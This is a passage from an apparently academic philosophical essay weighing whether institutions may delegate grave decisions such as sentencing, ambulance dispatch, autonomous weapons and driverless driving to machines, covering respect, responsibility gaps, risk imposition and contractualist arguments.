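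It is also unclear how far the argument applies beyond weapons. It was meant to exempt driverless cars, on the ground that a car's job is to get people somewhere safely and only rarely to decide who should be hurt. Dispatch software falls in between, because it constantly chooses between patients but mostly does so by estimating facts, such as how likely a patient is to die in the next ten minutes. If people have already decided that the patients most likely to die come first, the software makes few moral judgments of its own. The argument applies more strongly to a machine that decides what a prisoner deserves.

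### Moral receptiveness

The philosopher Linda Eggert (2023) gives a fuller account of what machines lack, which she calls moral receptiveness. People who have it can perceive the moral features of a situation as moral features and reason about how they bear on each other, even in situations they weren't trained for. They also want to get the decision right and worry that they might not. Eggert thinks this worry is valuable in itself. Some decisions should be difficult, and a person who found it easy to choose which of two patients to let die would have missed something about the choice.

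Eggert also frames the objection as a duty that people owe one another to entrust moral judgments, as far as they can, only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. She thinks this duty explains why we would not appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, even one whose sentences were correct.

Eggert admits that many people have little moral receptiveness. She replies that we don't entrust grave decisions to just anyone, so the existence of callous people doesn't show that callousness is acceptable in a judge. This is a good reply, but it assumes that institutions select decision-makers for moral receptiveness, and most select for examination results and experience.

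Eggert leaves open which decisions call for a human decision-maker. Criminal sentencing probably does, unlike sorting recycling. The most likely cases are decisions that require a judgment about justice or sacrifice an innocent person's interests.

### Whether current language models have these capacities

Current language models can discuss moral problems, unlike the systems that philosophers had in mind in 2015. They learn from large amounts of human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so developers don't have to write out every moral principle a model will need. Researchers have begun to compare the models' moral judgments with people's, and the results are mixed.

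In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher. These ratings are an imperfect test, since fluent advice may seem wise when it isn't.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave realistic dilemmas to several models and to human participants. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Such a model might answer "no" both when someone asks whether to report a colleague and when she asks whether to keep quiet. A judge who did that would not be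 responding to the reasons in the case. The study tested models that developers have since replaced, so it doesn't show how current models would answer.

Neither study shows whether a model acts for moral reasons, and the answer depends on what moral judgment requires. If it is the ability to adjust principles and particular verdicts until they fit, current models at least seem to have some of it. Given a principle and a counterexample, they often produce a sensible revision, so it is hard to maintain that no machine could ever do this. If moral judgment requires felt experience, conversation won't settle the question, because a model trained on human writing can describe remorse whether or not it feels any. Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are "moral zombies" that lack the sentience needed to be moved by reasons.

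Newer work still differs on whether autonomous systems could become moral agents. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka (2026) grants that systems which pursue goals with little human input are rudimentary agents, but she sees no reason to presume that they will become able to reflect on themselves or recognise another person as a moral equal. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Zoë Porter (2021) holds that the systems of her day were not moral agents but thinks that later ones could be. She would give an adaptive system a small share of moral responsibility if it learned to act out of genuine regard for others.

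The premise about machines' capacities is therefore less secure than it looked in 2015, at least as a claim about every possible machine. It is still true of most software that institutions use for critical decisions. A program that computes a risk score from a defendant's age and criminal record can't consider whether the score is a good reason to lock him up.

### Respect for the person whom the decision affects

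Eggert points out an awkward consequence of objections that rest entirely on what the decision-maker lacks. Part of what makes it wrong for the surgeon in Transplant to kill the healthy patient may be that she would be treating him as a supply of organs. A surgical robot has no intentions or attitudes, so it wouldn't be treating him as anything. If the wrong lay wholly in the killer's attitude, a hospital could make the killing permissible by giving the job to the robot, which is absurd. One way to avoid this conclusion is to ask what the patient has a right to, regardless of whether his killer has intentions or attitudes.

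Arguments from respect do this. Their common form is:

1. Someone over whose life or liberty others decide has a claim to respect, even if the decision goes against him.
2. Respect requires that a person make the decision, understanding what it means for him.
3. When a machine decides, no person does this.
4. Therefore the decision fails to respect him, even if it is correct.

Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) applies the argument to killing in war. Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers must treat even an enemy as a person in whatever they intentionally do to him. A soldier who holds his fire because a man is unarmed acknowledges something about that man. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody stands in this relation to the people it kills. Sparrow says that in a sense nobody decides whether they should live or die.

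He raises the best objection himself. We could regard the weapon as a tool, in which case the relation holds between the officer who launches it and the people who die. She doesn't know who they are, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who is inside it either. A landmine kills whoever comes along. If those weapons are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why an autonomous one isn't.

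Sparrow notes that people who promote autonomous weapons can't comfortably call them mere tools while praising their ability to make complex decisions. But he concedes that some of the weapons in development probably have no agency and carry out the intentions of whoever commands their use.

Sparrow also argues that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, yet nearly everyone regards it as a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Surveys find strong public hostility to letting robots kill, and Sparrow takes this to mean that using them to kill expresses disrespect too.

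Sparrow's objection rests on a convention about what expresses disrespect, so it depends on public opinion rather than on how well the technology works. If people got used to autonomous weapons, using them might stop expressing disrespect. Sparrow could answer that the duty to respect an enemy is permanent even though its requirements change, as they do for the treatment of corpses, but that answer gives no reason to keep this particular convention. Some of the hostility to these weapons may also come from a belief that they will hit the wrong people, which could turn out to be false.

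Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, rejected Sparrow's distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones as illusory. They added that using autonomous weapons in an attack would be consistent with respect if soldiers could permissibly carry out the attack and the weapons would kill fewer civilians.

Purves and Jenkins, writing later with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, explore a different account of the disrespect. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life. On this view, a commander who sends a machine acts on a permission her enemies never gave. If the argument works, it applies only to soldiers. Patients who call an ambulance, for example, haven't given up any right that only a human dispatcher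 could take advantage of.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka defends a version that does apply in hospitals and courts. She considers decisions by people who have duties to a particular person, such as a doctor's to a patient or a judge's to a defendant. She draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people can claim simply as moral agents, regardless of their merits. In her view, this respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of a grave decision, which means taking responsibility for it with an awareness of what it will do to this person's life.

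A judge who sentences a man to life in prison has to look at him, grasp what she is taking from him and make the sentence her own. If she merely reads out a computer's recommendation, nobody has done this, even if experts would agree that the sentence was right. Susienka considers whether machine judges would treat everyone as equals, since everyone would face the same machine, and replies that they would treat everyone the same but would not recognise anyone.

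She argues in part that a machine's output describes people who resemble the defendant in limited respects, when he deserves a judgment about himself. She overstates this when she says that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. If nine out of ten patients with a certain scan result have a tumour, a doctor has an excellent reason to investigate any patient with that result. Human judgment also relies on experience of other people. Still, the defendant can reasonably ask that someone consider whether the generalisation fits him.

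Susienka requires a human being to endorse the judgment for the particular person being judged. A judge who used software would seem to meet this standard if she studied its recommendation and adopted it for reasons she could defend. Susienka doubts that many judges would do this, given the pressure on reviewers to accept the software's recommendations.

Her argument fits ambulance dispatch less well. She treats decisions that people must make under severe time pressure as a separate problem. A dispatcher with three callers waiting has a few seconds to choose, and nobody expects her to consider what the choice means for each of them. If there is a lack of recognition, the emergency causes much of it.

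The standard reply to arguments from respect is that human officials are often indifferent. A judge may deal with dozens of defendants in a morning and barely look at them. Soldiers' attitudes can be worse than indifferent. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Medical Command's Office of the Surgeon General, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

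The claim that people deserve recognition can hold even if human decision-makers often fail to give it, just as children deserve care even though many parents neglect them. Sparrow observes that it is reasonable to demand full compliance from human soldiers, even if they seldom achieve it, because they are able to comply. Likewise, a judge who ignores a defendant breaks a duty she could have kept.

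But if the reply is right, we lose less by delegating. If only one judge in ten attends to the person in front of her, replacing all ten with software removes recognition from one case in ten. The argument also gives courts that keep human judges a reason to assign each judge fewer cases, since a human signature on an unread file has no moral weight.

Susienka would rather repair human institutions than give up on them, but she doesn't want to stop someone whom biased courts have mistreated from choosing a machine. She also accepts that in an imperfect world, using a machine may sometimes be the best option overall. If people can waive the claim to a human decision, the claim belongs to them and isn't a general ban on machine judges.

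It is still unclear how free such a choice is. Sparrow discusses reports that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. He replies that their consent hardly justifies the drones, because the alternative was a worse threat. A defendant who chooses a machine because the judges are racist is in a similar position. His choice may be wise, but it doesn't excuse the state for offering him only those two options.

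### Whether delegating diminishes the person who delegates

Susienka thinks that people who hand grave decisions to machines may themselves lose the habit of moral judgment, and with it part of what gives a human life its dignity. A judge who applies a harsh law has to confront what it does to people, and may start to ask whether it should be the law. Juries sometimes refuse to convict for this reason. If software issued the same sentences, nobody would regularly have to face that question. Susienka connects this to John Dewey's view that a democracy needs citizens who feel effectively responsible for their society.

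Much of this is a prediction. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors may get worse at spotting growths after they start using software, but spotting a growth isn't a moral skill. Delegation could have the opposite effect if doctors who read fewer scans spent more time talking to patients. Ministers and hospital directors already delegate most decisions to other people, and nobody considers that degrading. Susienka can reply that when a director delegates to a doctor, the doctor still bears the weight of the decision. That is a good answer on behalf of the patient, but it doesn't show that delegating to a machine harms the director more than delegating to a doctor does.

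Even if the loss is real, it can't justify much. Suppose that sentencing defendants makes a judge wiser and more responsible, but that she imprisons more innocent people than the software would. Her moral development is a poor justification for imprisoning them. The argument has more force when nobody else is harmed, such as when citizens spend time debating a policy that a program could have drafted in seconds.

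### Who answers for the harm

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harms caused by learning machines whose makers and users can't control or predict them. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the idea into an argument against autonomous weapons. In general form it is:

1. People may give a machine authority over lives only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the wrongful harm it does.
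2. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if they had enough control over the harm and enough knowledge of it.
3. When an autonomous machine causes harm that nobody foresaw, no human being had that control and knowledge, and the machine itself can't be responsible.
4. Therefore people may not give such a machine authority over lives.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and has calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow finds nobody to try for the aircraft's attack. The programmers couldn't predict what a system that learns and chooses for itself would do, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing the aircraft makes little sense if it can't suffer.

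Sparrow thinks we owe even our enemies someone who will accept responsibility for killing them, and that otherwise we treat them "like vermin". Their families, in his view, are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also argues on consequentialist grounds that armies would have little to restrain them if prosecutors could never identify a war criminal. He allows that accidents happen in any war without anyone being to blame, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes this the usual result.

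The responsibility gap arises only if a machine is independent enough to relieve its users of responsibility, yet not enough of an agent to bear responsibility itself. Sparrow expects even very advanced machines to meet both conditions. But most machines in use now are much simpler, and by 2016 he suspected that his argument relied on a richer idea of autonomy than those weapons require. In *The Soldier's Share*, Kevin Schieman argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killing by autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

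Purves, Jenkins and Strawser note that the gap also applies to praise, since there might be nobody to praise if an autonomous weapon performed admirably. Few people find that troubling, which suggests that the concern about blame has to do with what victims need, since a grieving family needs an answer in a way that a grateful one doesn't.

### Ways to close the gap

Eggert argues that a duty to compensate doesn't require blame. People can owe compensation because they caused a harm or because they benefited from an injustice. An ambulance service could pay the family of every patient who died through a software error, without having to prove that anyone was at fault. The payment would meet the family's financial needs, but it would not show who decided that the patient should wait or provide a basis for punishing anyone. An institution might also come to treat the payments as a fee for causing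 deaths. Eggert says that being able to compensate people does not make it more permissible to harm them.

Another proposal is that someone accept responsibility in advance. The director of the ambulance service might sign a document agreeing to answer for whatever the software does. She can take on duties this way, such as duties to investigate, apologise and pay, but it is doubtful that she can take on guilt. If she has been careful and the software still makes an unforeseeable error, she hasn't done wrong just because she signed.

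It is also unclear whom to ask. The natural candidates are those who benefit from the software, but in an ambulance service they are mainly the patients. And an institution may pick somebody junior. Susienka quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 study for the Council of Europe, that human supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for a system they only partly control.

The most promising proposal is to look for fault in the decision to use the machine. An officer is reckless if she knows that a weapon might attack people who are surrendering and launches it among them anyway. If she should have known but didn't, she is negligent. This covers many real cases, but not harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and Eggert thinks it underestimates how independently some systems act.

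Porter tries to cover those cases as well. She describes a well-run care home where a robot helps elderly residents stand up. A resident called Tom states his preference in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the combination makes the robot pull too hard and injure his shoulders. Nobody in the home controlled or foresaw this. Porter argues that the harm is still attributable to the staff who used the robot and the people who designed and approved it, because they chose to let it act in their place.

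She treats blame as a separate question. They deserve it if they were negligent, if they considered only the size and likelihood of the risk and ignored moral values, or if their purpose didn't justify exposing Tom to the risk. So Tom can always demand an explanation from somebody, but sometimes nobody will have acted wrongly.

Surgeons, for example, must already account for a patient's death after a careful operation, though they may have done nothing wrong. Porter's account therefore makes responsibility gaps much less disturbing. The remaining difference is how often someone is to blame. A dispatcher who sends an ambulance to the wrong street because she was reading her phone has wronged the caller. If software sends it there, it may be that no one was careless, in which case the caller's family has no wrongdoer to hold to account.

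The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests building machines that respond appropriately when people blame them. A military robot will sometimes make mistakes, so it would be useful if it could interpret people's anger and correct itself. This might serve one purpose of blame, preventing a repetition, but it probably wouldn't satisfy a family that wants someone to acknowledge a wrong.

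### Reducing harm or being able to put it right

Eggert agrees that accountability matters for its own sake. Other things being equal, a world where people can put wrongs right is better than one where they can't. But other things may not be equal, because a machine could reduce harm while leaving nobody to answer for the harm that remains.

The ambulance service has this problem if the software saves lives but leaves nobody to blame for the deaths that still occur. Suppose 15 of the 60 preventable deaths under human dispatchers result from carelessness for which a dispatcher can be held responsible, while nobody is at fault for any of the 40 deaths under the software. If the service keeps its dispatchers for the sake of accountability, 20 more patients die each year so that 15 families have someone to hold responsible.

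Eggert says it would seem fetishistic to prefer more harm to innocent people just so that someone can be blamed for it. This would treat people as means, since some would suffer harm just so that others could compensate them. It would also get the reasons the wrong way round. We care whether a harm was wrongful because we care about people's rights, above all their right not to be harmed.

Taken strictly, this rules out accepting even one additional death for the sake of accountability. Yet Eggert also says that the possibility of righting wrongs could in principle outweigh other considerations, and that its weight may vary from case to case. The two claims are compatible if the other considerations are things like cost and convenience. A service could rightly pay more for software that keeps records good enough to trace an error to a person, or accept a slower system for the same reason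 if nobody died because of the delay.

Accountability can also prevent harm, because a manufacturer that expects to answer for deaths will test its software more carefully. But the service should count this benefit in its estimate of deaths under each arrangement, and it can't then count it again as a separate reason to keep the dispatchers.

A defender of Sparrow could reject Eggert's description of the choice. The surgeon in Transplant refuses to kill one patient because she thinks there are things she may not do to people, however many lives that would save, and not because she prefers that five die. Similarly, an army might refuse to kill anyone in a way that nobody will answer for, and regard this as a limit on its own conduct. On that view, accountability is a condition that any killing has to meet, so the army isn't trading lives for it.

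This position is coherent for weapons, because an army that uses them kills people. It is much harder to apply to ambulance dispatch, where the service chooses whom to rescue first and some patients will die waiting under any arrangement.

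## Duties that speak for delegation

If some patients will die waiting under any arrangement the ambulance service chooses, the service owes something to those whom a better arrangement would save. A deontologist can therefore argue for delegation without adding up the lives saved. One well-known argument of this kind was first made about military drones.

### The principle of unnecessary risk

In 2010 Strawser proposed what he called the principle of unnecessary risk. It applies to anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal. Other things being equal, she must not expose him to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means could not. The means must also be just, and must not make the world worse. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes the principle and Strawser's application of it to drones, which has roughly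 these steps:

1. Commanders have a duty to protect people who are carrying out a justified act, as far as they can without making those people less able to act justly.
2. A drone protects its pilot in this way, because he flies it from far outside the fighting.
3. Therefore commanders have a duty to use drones.

A commander who sends a pilot over enemy guns when a drone would have done the job wrongs that pilot, even if the pilot comes home unhurt, so the argument does not depend on total welfare. It gives no reason to use drones in an unjust war, because the pilots would not be carrying out a justified act.

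Some critics think it is unfair to kill people who can't fight back, and Galliott challenged Strawser on this point in *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), Strawser sees drones as one more step in a long history of moving soldiers away from their enemies. If bombing from a great height is permissible, distance alone can't make using drones wrong.

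The danger to civilians is a more serious problem. The just war theorist Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some danger to spare civilians. In the Kosovo war of 1999, about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody, and the ethicist Martin Cook remarked that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower. Drones can fly low without endangering a pilot. Olsthoorn points out that refusing to use them might therefore put both soldiers and civilians in more danger just to prove the soldiers' courage. But he adds that governments also use drones where they would never send a manned aircraft, and in those cases the alternative is no attack. Strawser's principle helps a commander choose how to carry out a mission, but she needs other reasons to justify the mission itself.

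Purves, Jenkins and Strawser found the same reasoning compelling for fully autonomous weapons, even though they objected to those weapons on other grounds. But it supports autonomous weapons less than it seems to, because a drone pilot is already out of range. Taking him off the controls spares him psychological harm but hardly any risk of death. Autonomy protects soldiers' lives mainly when remote control fails and the alternative is to send people, for example when the enemy jams the radio link. The principle also requires the means to be just, and anyone who thinks it unjust to let a machine kill without acting for moral reasons will deny that an autonomous weapon meets that requirement.

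### Imposing avoidable risk on other people

An ambulance dispatcher works in an office, so software would not make her safer. Her callers are the ones at risk, and an argument about driving fits their case better. It comes partly from Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who opposes autonomous weapons. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to endanger others who haven't consented, which is why the public already resents drunk drivers. Once driverless cars are safer for third parties than human drivers, anyone who takes the wheel adds an avoidable risk. Sparrow and Howard call such a person the moral equivalent of a drunk robot and think the law should eventually stop her from driving. Until driverless cars are that safe, they think it is unethical to sell them.

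They expect lawsuits to bring about the change. An injured pedestrian could sue a driver for negligently switching off the safer system, or sue the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel.

The difficulty is that people tolerate many avoidable risks. Lower speed limits and devices that stop cars from speeding would both save lives, yet few drivers want either. Sparrow and Howard reply that the public will see a speed limiter as a restriction and a driverless car as an improvement. That may predict public opinion well, but it doesn't explain why one avoidable risk is wrong and the other isn't. A better answer is that the benefit of taking a risk has to be worth the danger to other people. Someone who can travel without driving has only the pleasure of driving to justify that danger.

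A car can also be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers, because a small number of young or reckless people cause most fatal crashes. Suppose that over some distance nine drivers in ten each cause one serious crash and the tenth causes 21, for an average of three. A driverless car that causes two is safer than the average driver but twice as dangerous as most of the people it replaces. Sparrow and Howard note that a consequentialist would introduce such a car at once, while a Kantian, who thinks about what we owe to each individual, might wait until it was safer than most drivers or even the best driver. They expect engineers to close the gap between these standards quickly, and they think governments should reason as utilitarians about public health anyway.

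The appeal to utilitarianism sets the Kantian's question aside. If each driver has a duty to avoid endangering others needlessly, whether a driver should give up the wheel depends on how dangerous that driver is. The tenth driver has a duty to give it up, but the other nine would make the road more dangerous by doing so. A legislature that couldn't tell them apart might still need a single rule for all ten.

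Unlike a driver, who creates the danger to a pedestrian, an ambulance service doesn't cause its callers' heart attacks. If it keeps dispatchers who are worse than the software, it fails to save people it could have saved, and most deontologists think the duty to rescue is weaker than the duty not to harm. But this does little to excuse the service, because it has accepted a special obligation to its callers, who might have gone straight to hospital if they hadn't been relying on it.

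### Treating like cases alike

A man with chest pain may get an ambulance at once from one dispatcher and a twenty-minute wait from another. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. A deontologist can object to it even if the errors cancel out on average, because the two outcomes differ for a reason that has nothing to do with the patient. A program that always gives the same output for the same input removes the variation, and a written protocol for dispatchers reduces it.

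Consistency is not enough for equal treatment, though. Two callers are alike only if they share the features that matter, and a program can compare them only on the features in its data. If software always underrates heart attacks in women, it is consistent but still unfair to those women. Some programs aren't even consistent. The language models that Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested could reverse their advice when someone reworded the question, so a caller's choice of words might affect how long he waits.

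In *Automation Rights* (2024), the law professor Orly Lobel defends a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, wherever a machine outperforms people. Her grounds include equal treatment, the duty of care in private law, and the duty of governments to govern effectively. She points out that European law gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, but that no law gave them a matching right to a machine when she wrote. She wants lawmakers to compare human and automated systems on accuracy and also on how many people each can serve, how easily others can explain its decisions and detect its failures, how quickly it is likely to improve, and who is liable when it goes wrong.

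Lobel's precedent comes from aviation, where international rules let aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot and their instruments are accurate enough. Safety rules here do require people to give up control. But the autopilot holds an altitude that people have chosen, trained pilots remain in the cockpit, and nobody has to decide whose interests matter more. The precedent is therefore better evidence for delegating a well-defined task than for delegating criminal sentencing or medical diagnosis.

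A right to a machine also differs from a duty to use one. A patient with the right can waive it and ask for a doctor, but Lobel would sometimes prohibit human intervention. She cites experiments in which patients gave up better care so that a person would decide, which she considers irrational. Yet a patient who risks only his own health may reasonably care about more than accuracy, particularly if the arguments from respect have any merit. A prohibition is easier to defend when the human decision endangers someone else, such as the next caller who needs the same ambulance.

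### What each person could accept in advance

Contractualists, of whom T. M. Scanlon is the best known, judge an arrangement by whether anyone affected could reasonably reject it, which provides a further argument for delegation. The ambulance service has to choose before anyone knows who will need it. With dispatchers, 60 of its 100,000 serious calls a year end in a preventable death, a risk of 6 in 10,000 per call. With the software deciding alone, the risk is 4 in 10,000. If everybody faces the same risk, each resident is safer with the software and can accept it for her own sake.

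A consequentialist would reach the same conclusion from the total alone. The argument from advance acceptance must hold for each resident separately, so a single resident with a good enough reason to refuse can block it.

Some residents might have good reason to refuse the software. Suppose that 10,000 of the calls come from people whose accent it often misunderstands, and that their risk of death rises from 6 to 10 in 10,000, so ten of them die instead of six. If 30 of the other callers die, the total is still 40. The service could answer the objection by sending calls from people with the accent to dispatchers, which would also reduce the total to 36.

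Simpson and Müller judge autonomous weapons mainly by whether they redistribute risk fairly. They start with ordinary engineering, where a bridge has to withstand reasonably expected loads and floods, but perhaps not a once-in-300-years flood. How reliable it must be depends on whom a collapse would harm as well as how much harm it would do. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what justifies imposing a risk on people who neither consent to it nor expect to gain from it. Unlike ambulance callers, civilians near a battlefield may not expect to gain if a new weapon merely shifts danger from soldiers to them.

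The argument also needs a limit, or it would permit the killing in Transplant. If surgeons could kill one healthy patient whenever his organs would save five, everyone's risk of dying might fall, and everyone could accept the policy in advance. Most deontologists would still reject it, because the surgeons would be using the patient's body. The ambulance software doesn't use anyone, because the callers who get an ambulance would do just as well if the ones who wait had never called.

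### The 12 who would have lived

On the earlier assumption about the overlap, 12 of the people who die under the software would have survived with a dispatcher. Their families can object that a low risk beforehand does not help someone who has died. Each of the 12 lost their life, whereas switching to the software reduced any other resident's risk by only 2 in 10,000 per call. If an arrangement has to be acceptable to people as their lives actually turn out, this looks like a strong reason to reject the software.

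But the same standard applies to the 32 people who would die only if the service kept its dispatchers. Each of them would lose his whole life too, so his complaint is equal to that of any one of the 12. It is hard to see why the service should keep the dispatchers simply because it had them first. If numbers can break the tie, the service should use the software.

A driverless car is a harder case, because it can kill a pedestrian whom a human driver would not have hit. If the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to rescue, the manufacturer can't justify that death to the pedestrian's family just by pointing to the people its cars avoid hitting. A better answer is that human drivers kill people too. A city that allows any traffic is choosing between ways of endangering pedestrians, and driverless cars endanger them less.

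The argument from advance acceptance also relies on nobody knowing beforehand who the 12 will be. If the service studied the calls on which software and dispatchers disagree, it might find that most of the 12 would be elderly people with unusual symptoms. Those people would then have the same reason to refuse as the callers with the accent. The service can't avoid this problem by not doing the study, because people's acceptance means little if it depends on someone deliberately leaving facts undiscovered.

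### Whether duties bind a machine's acts

These arguments concern what people may do with machines, whereas Eggert asks whether duties apply to what the machines themselves do. Philosophers usually think that violating someone's right means breaching a duty to that person. If a driverless car has no duties, it is unclear how it could violate the rights of a pedestrian it hits. Eggert doesn't think we can treat the pedestrian as merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning. She also doubts that programming the car to behave as though it had duties would give it any.

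The problem is worst for constraints that depend on the agent's attitude. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Most people think pushing him is wrong. If it is wrong partly because the pusher treats the man as a means, then, as with the surgical robot in Transplant, an act forbidden to people might be permissible for a machine. Eggert then considers whoever put the robot on the bridge. It is hard to see what is wrong with placing it there if the robot may push the man, but it is also hard to see how a person who may not push him herself may arrange for a robot to do it.

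Many deontologists distinguish a bomber who destroys a munitions factory, foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die, from one who kills civilians to terrify the rest of the population. If an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills the people next door, it may be impossible to tell which bomber the weapon resembles.

Eggert suggests relying on the rights of the people at risk, for example by programming weapons never to kill civilians. On this approach, the man on the bridge has the same right against machines as against people. The designer's intentions also matter, because someone who writes a rule that makes the robot push the man has chosen to use him. But a machine might learn such behaviour without anyone intending it. Suppose designers set the ambulance software to minimise deaths across the region, and it learns to send help slowly to dying callers who are registered organ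 donors. Fewer people would die, but the donors would still have a complaint, and the service would have a duty to look for such patterns and remove them.

### Whether a car may favour its passenger

Permissions are harder to transfer to machines than constraints are. Most people think a driver may decline to steer into the path of a runaway lorry to save two pedestrians if she would probably die. Eggert's problem of partiality is whether a driverless car may decline on its passenger's behalf. A government's duty of equal regard might require it to insist that cars minimise total harm. The car would then have to steer into the lorry's path, even though its passenger could permissibly decline to do so if she were driving.

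One argument for allowing a car not to sacrifice its passenger is that she is the one who would die, so her reason for refusing is the same whoever steers. People also hire bodyguards to put their safety first. An argument against is that the manufacturer, which would not die, makes the choice long beforehand for every car it sells. People who never ride in such cars are also always the pedestrians, and could reasonably refuse a rule that favours passengers. The limits on a driver's own permission may help settle the question. She may refuse to sacrifice herself, but she may not swerve into a pedestrian to escape the lorry. A regulator could apply the same limits to cars, which would leave passengers roughly as much protection as they could claim for themselves.

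Eggert also argues that the rules for autonomous weapons should be stricter than those for soldiers, because fear or ignorance may excuse a soldier who kills an innocent person but can't excuse a machine. This seems to confuse excuses with permissions. The soldier's act is impermissible too, and the excuse affects only how much we blame him.

Machines may also remove people's freedom to be cautious about risk. In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, Thoma observes that designers usually make artificial agents risk-neutral, while people are often risk-averse without being irrational or immoral. Suppose a dispatcher can send her only ambulance either to a patient it will certainly save or to a crash where it has a 40% chance of saving three people. She may permissibly choose the certain rescue. Risk-neutral software would always choose the crash, because that choice saves an average of 1.2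 lives. Over 100 such choices, it would save about 120 people instead of 100. Whether that gain is decisive depends on whether the software stands in for one dispatcher facing one choice or for the ambulance service, which faces all of them.

### Machines that ethics would bind

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, deny that a machine could be fully autonomous and yet free of duties. They distinguish autonomy from independence of human control. A robot that microwaves its owner's cat for dinner is independent, but they would not call it autonomous. Their argument runs:

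1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that coherent reasons must meet.
4. Therefore no autonomous action is unethical.

The third step comes from Kant. Suppose a man lies because deceiving people is convenient. Hooker and Kim think rationality requires him to choose this policy for everyone, because a reason that justifies his action must justify it for anyone else to whom it applies. But if everyone with that reason lied, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would stop being a way to deceive, so he can't coherently choose the policy. The argument doesn't assume that the agent is human, so it would bind a machine as well. The machine would not need feelings either. Hooker and Kim differ here from Eggert, who thinks a moral agent must want to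 get the decision right.

The conclusion implies that a murderer who plans for months never acts autonomously, since his reasons fail the test. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Hooker (2018) suggests that ethics would do better without the notion of responsibility, whereas Sparrow thinks we owe it to the families of the dead to hold someone responsible. The theory also offers little protection to someone buying a machine. If the machine harms people, the theory implies that it was not truly autonomous, but the buyer learns this only after the harm. Asking the machine for its reasons may not help, because current language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any output, whether or not that reason determined it.

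Machines with duties might have claims on us too. Hooker thinks that if we choose to treat a household robot as an agent, it would be wrong to throw it away because we want a newer one. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, see a problem whether or not machines become conscious. A machine without empathy may lack something that moral decisions require, but a machine intelligent enough to avoid that problem may have moral standing, which would make it troubling to create it to serve us.

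Hooker and Kim apply the same principles to the people who design machines, as long as the machines are not truly autonomous. In their example, the designer of a self-driving ambulance writes hundreds of narrow rules, each allowing the siren for a non-urgent trip between two particular places at a particular hour. Each rule seems harmless because it applies too rarely to change how other drivers behave. But the designer's real reason for all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren to save time, drivers would stop giving way. If a neural network controls the siren instead, the designer has to work out what would happen if every ambulance followed the network's output, which may be hard when nobody can say what the network is responding to.

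## Checking whether welfare and duty really conflict

People often present an objection to delegation as a matter of principle when it is really about something else. A woman who says that a computer has no right to refuse her father a hospital bed may be predicting that it will make mistakes, or she may be angry with a hospital that never listens to families. Neither complaint would show that welfare and duty conflict. Three tests help to tell whether they do:

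- Performance test: would the objection survive if the machine made no more errors than the best human?
- Official test: would it apply equally to an ordinary human official?
- Consent test: would it lapse if the affected person agreed to the machine?

If an objection disappears under the performance test, it is a contingent objection about welfare, and the estimate of deaths and injuries should already include it. The test uses the best human as its standard because an objector could otherwise reply that a better doctor would have decided correctly. The machine must also make no more errors for any particular group, or callers whose accent the ambulance software misunderstands would still have a complaint about accuracy.

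An objection to a machine's decision gives no reason to prefer a human official if it applies equally to both. Any judge might be wrong about a person, so the mere possibility of error doesn't favour a judge over a machine. But the objection that nobody considered how the decision would affect that person does favour a judge over a machine that can't consider it, even if some judges don't.

An objection can be serious even if consent removes it. Operating on a patient against her will is a grave wrong, for example, but the objection disappears if she consents. A hospital can therefore avoid the conflict between welfare and duty for patients who freely accept the machine's authority, but not for those who refuse it.

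### Four grounds for a right to a human decision

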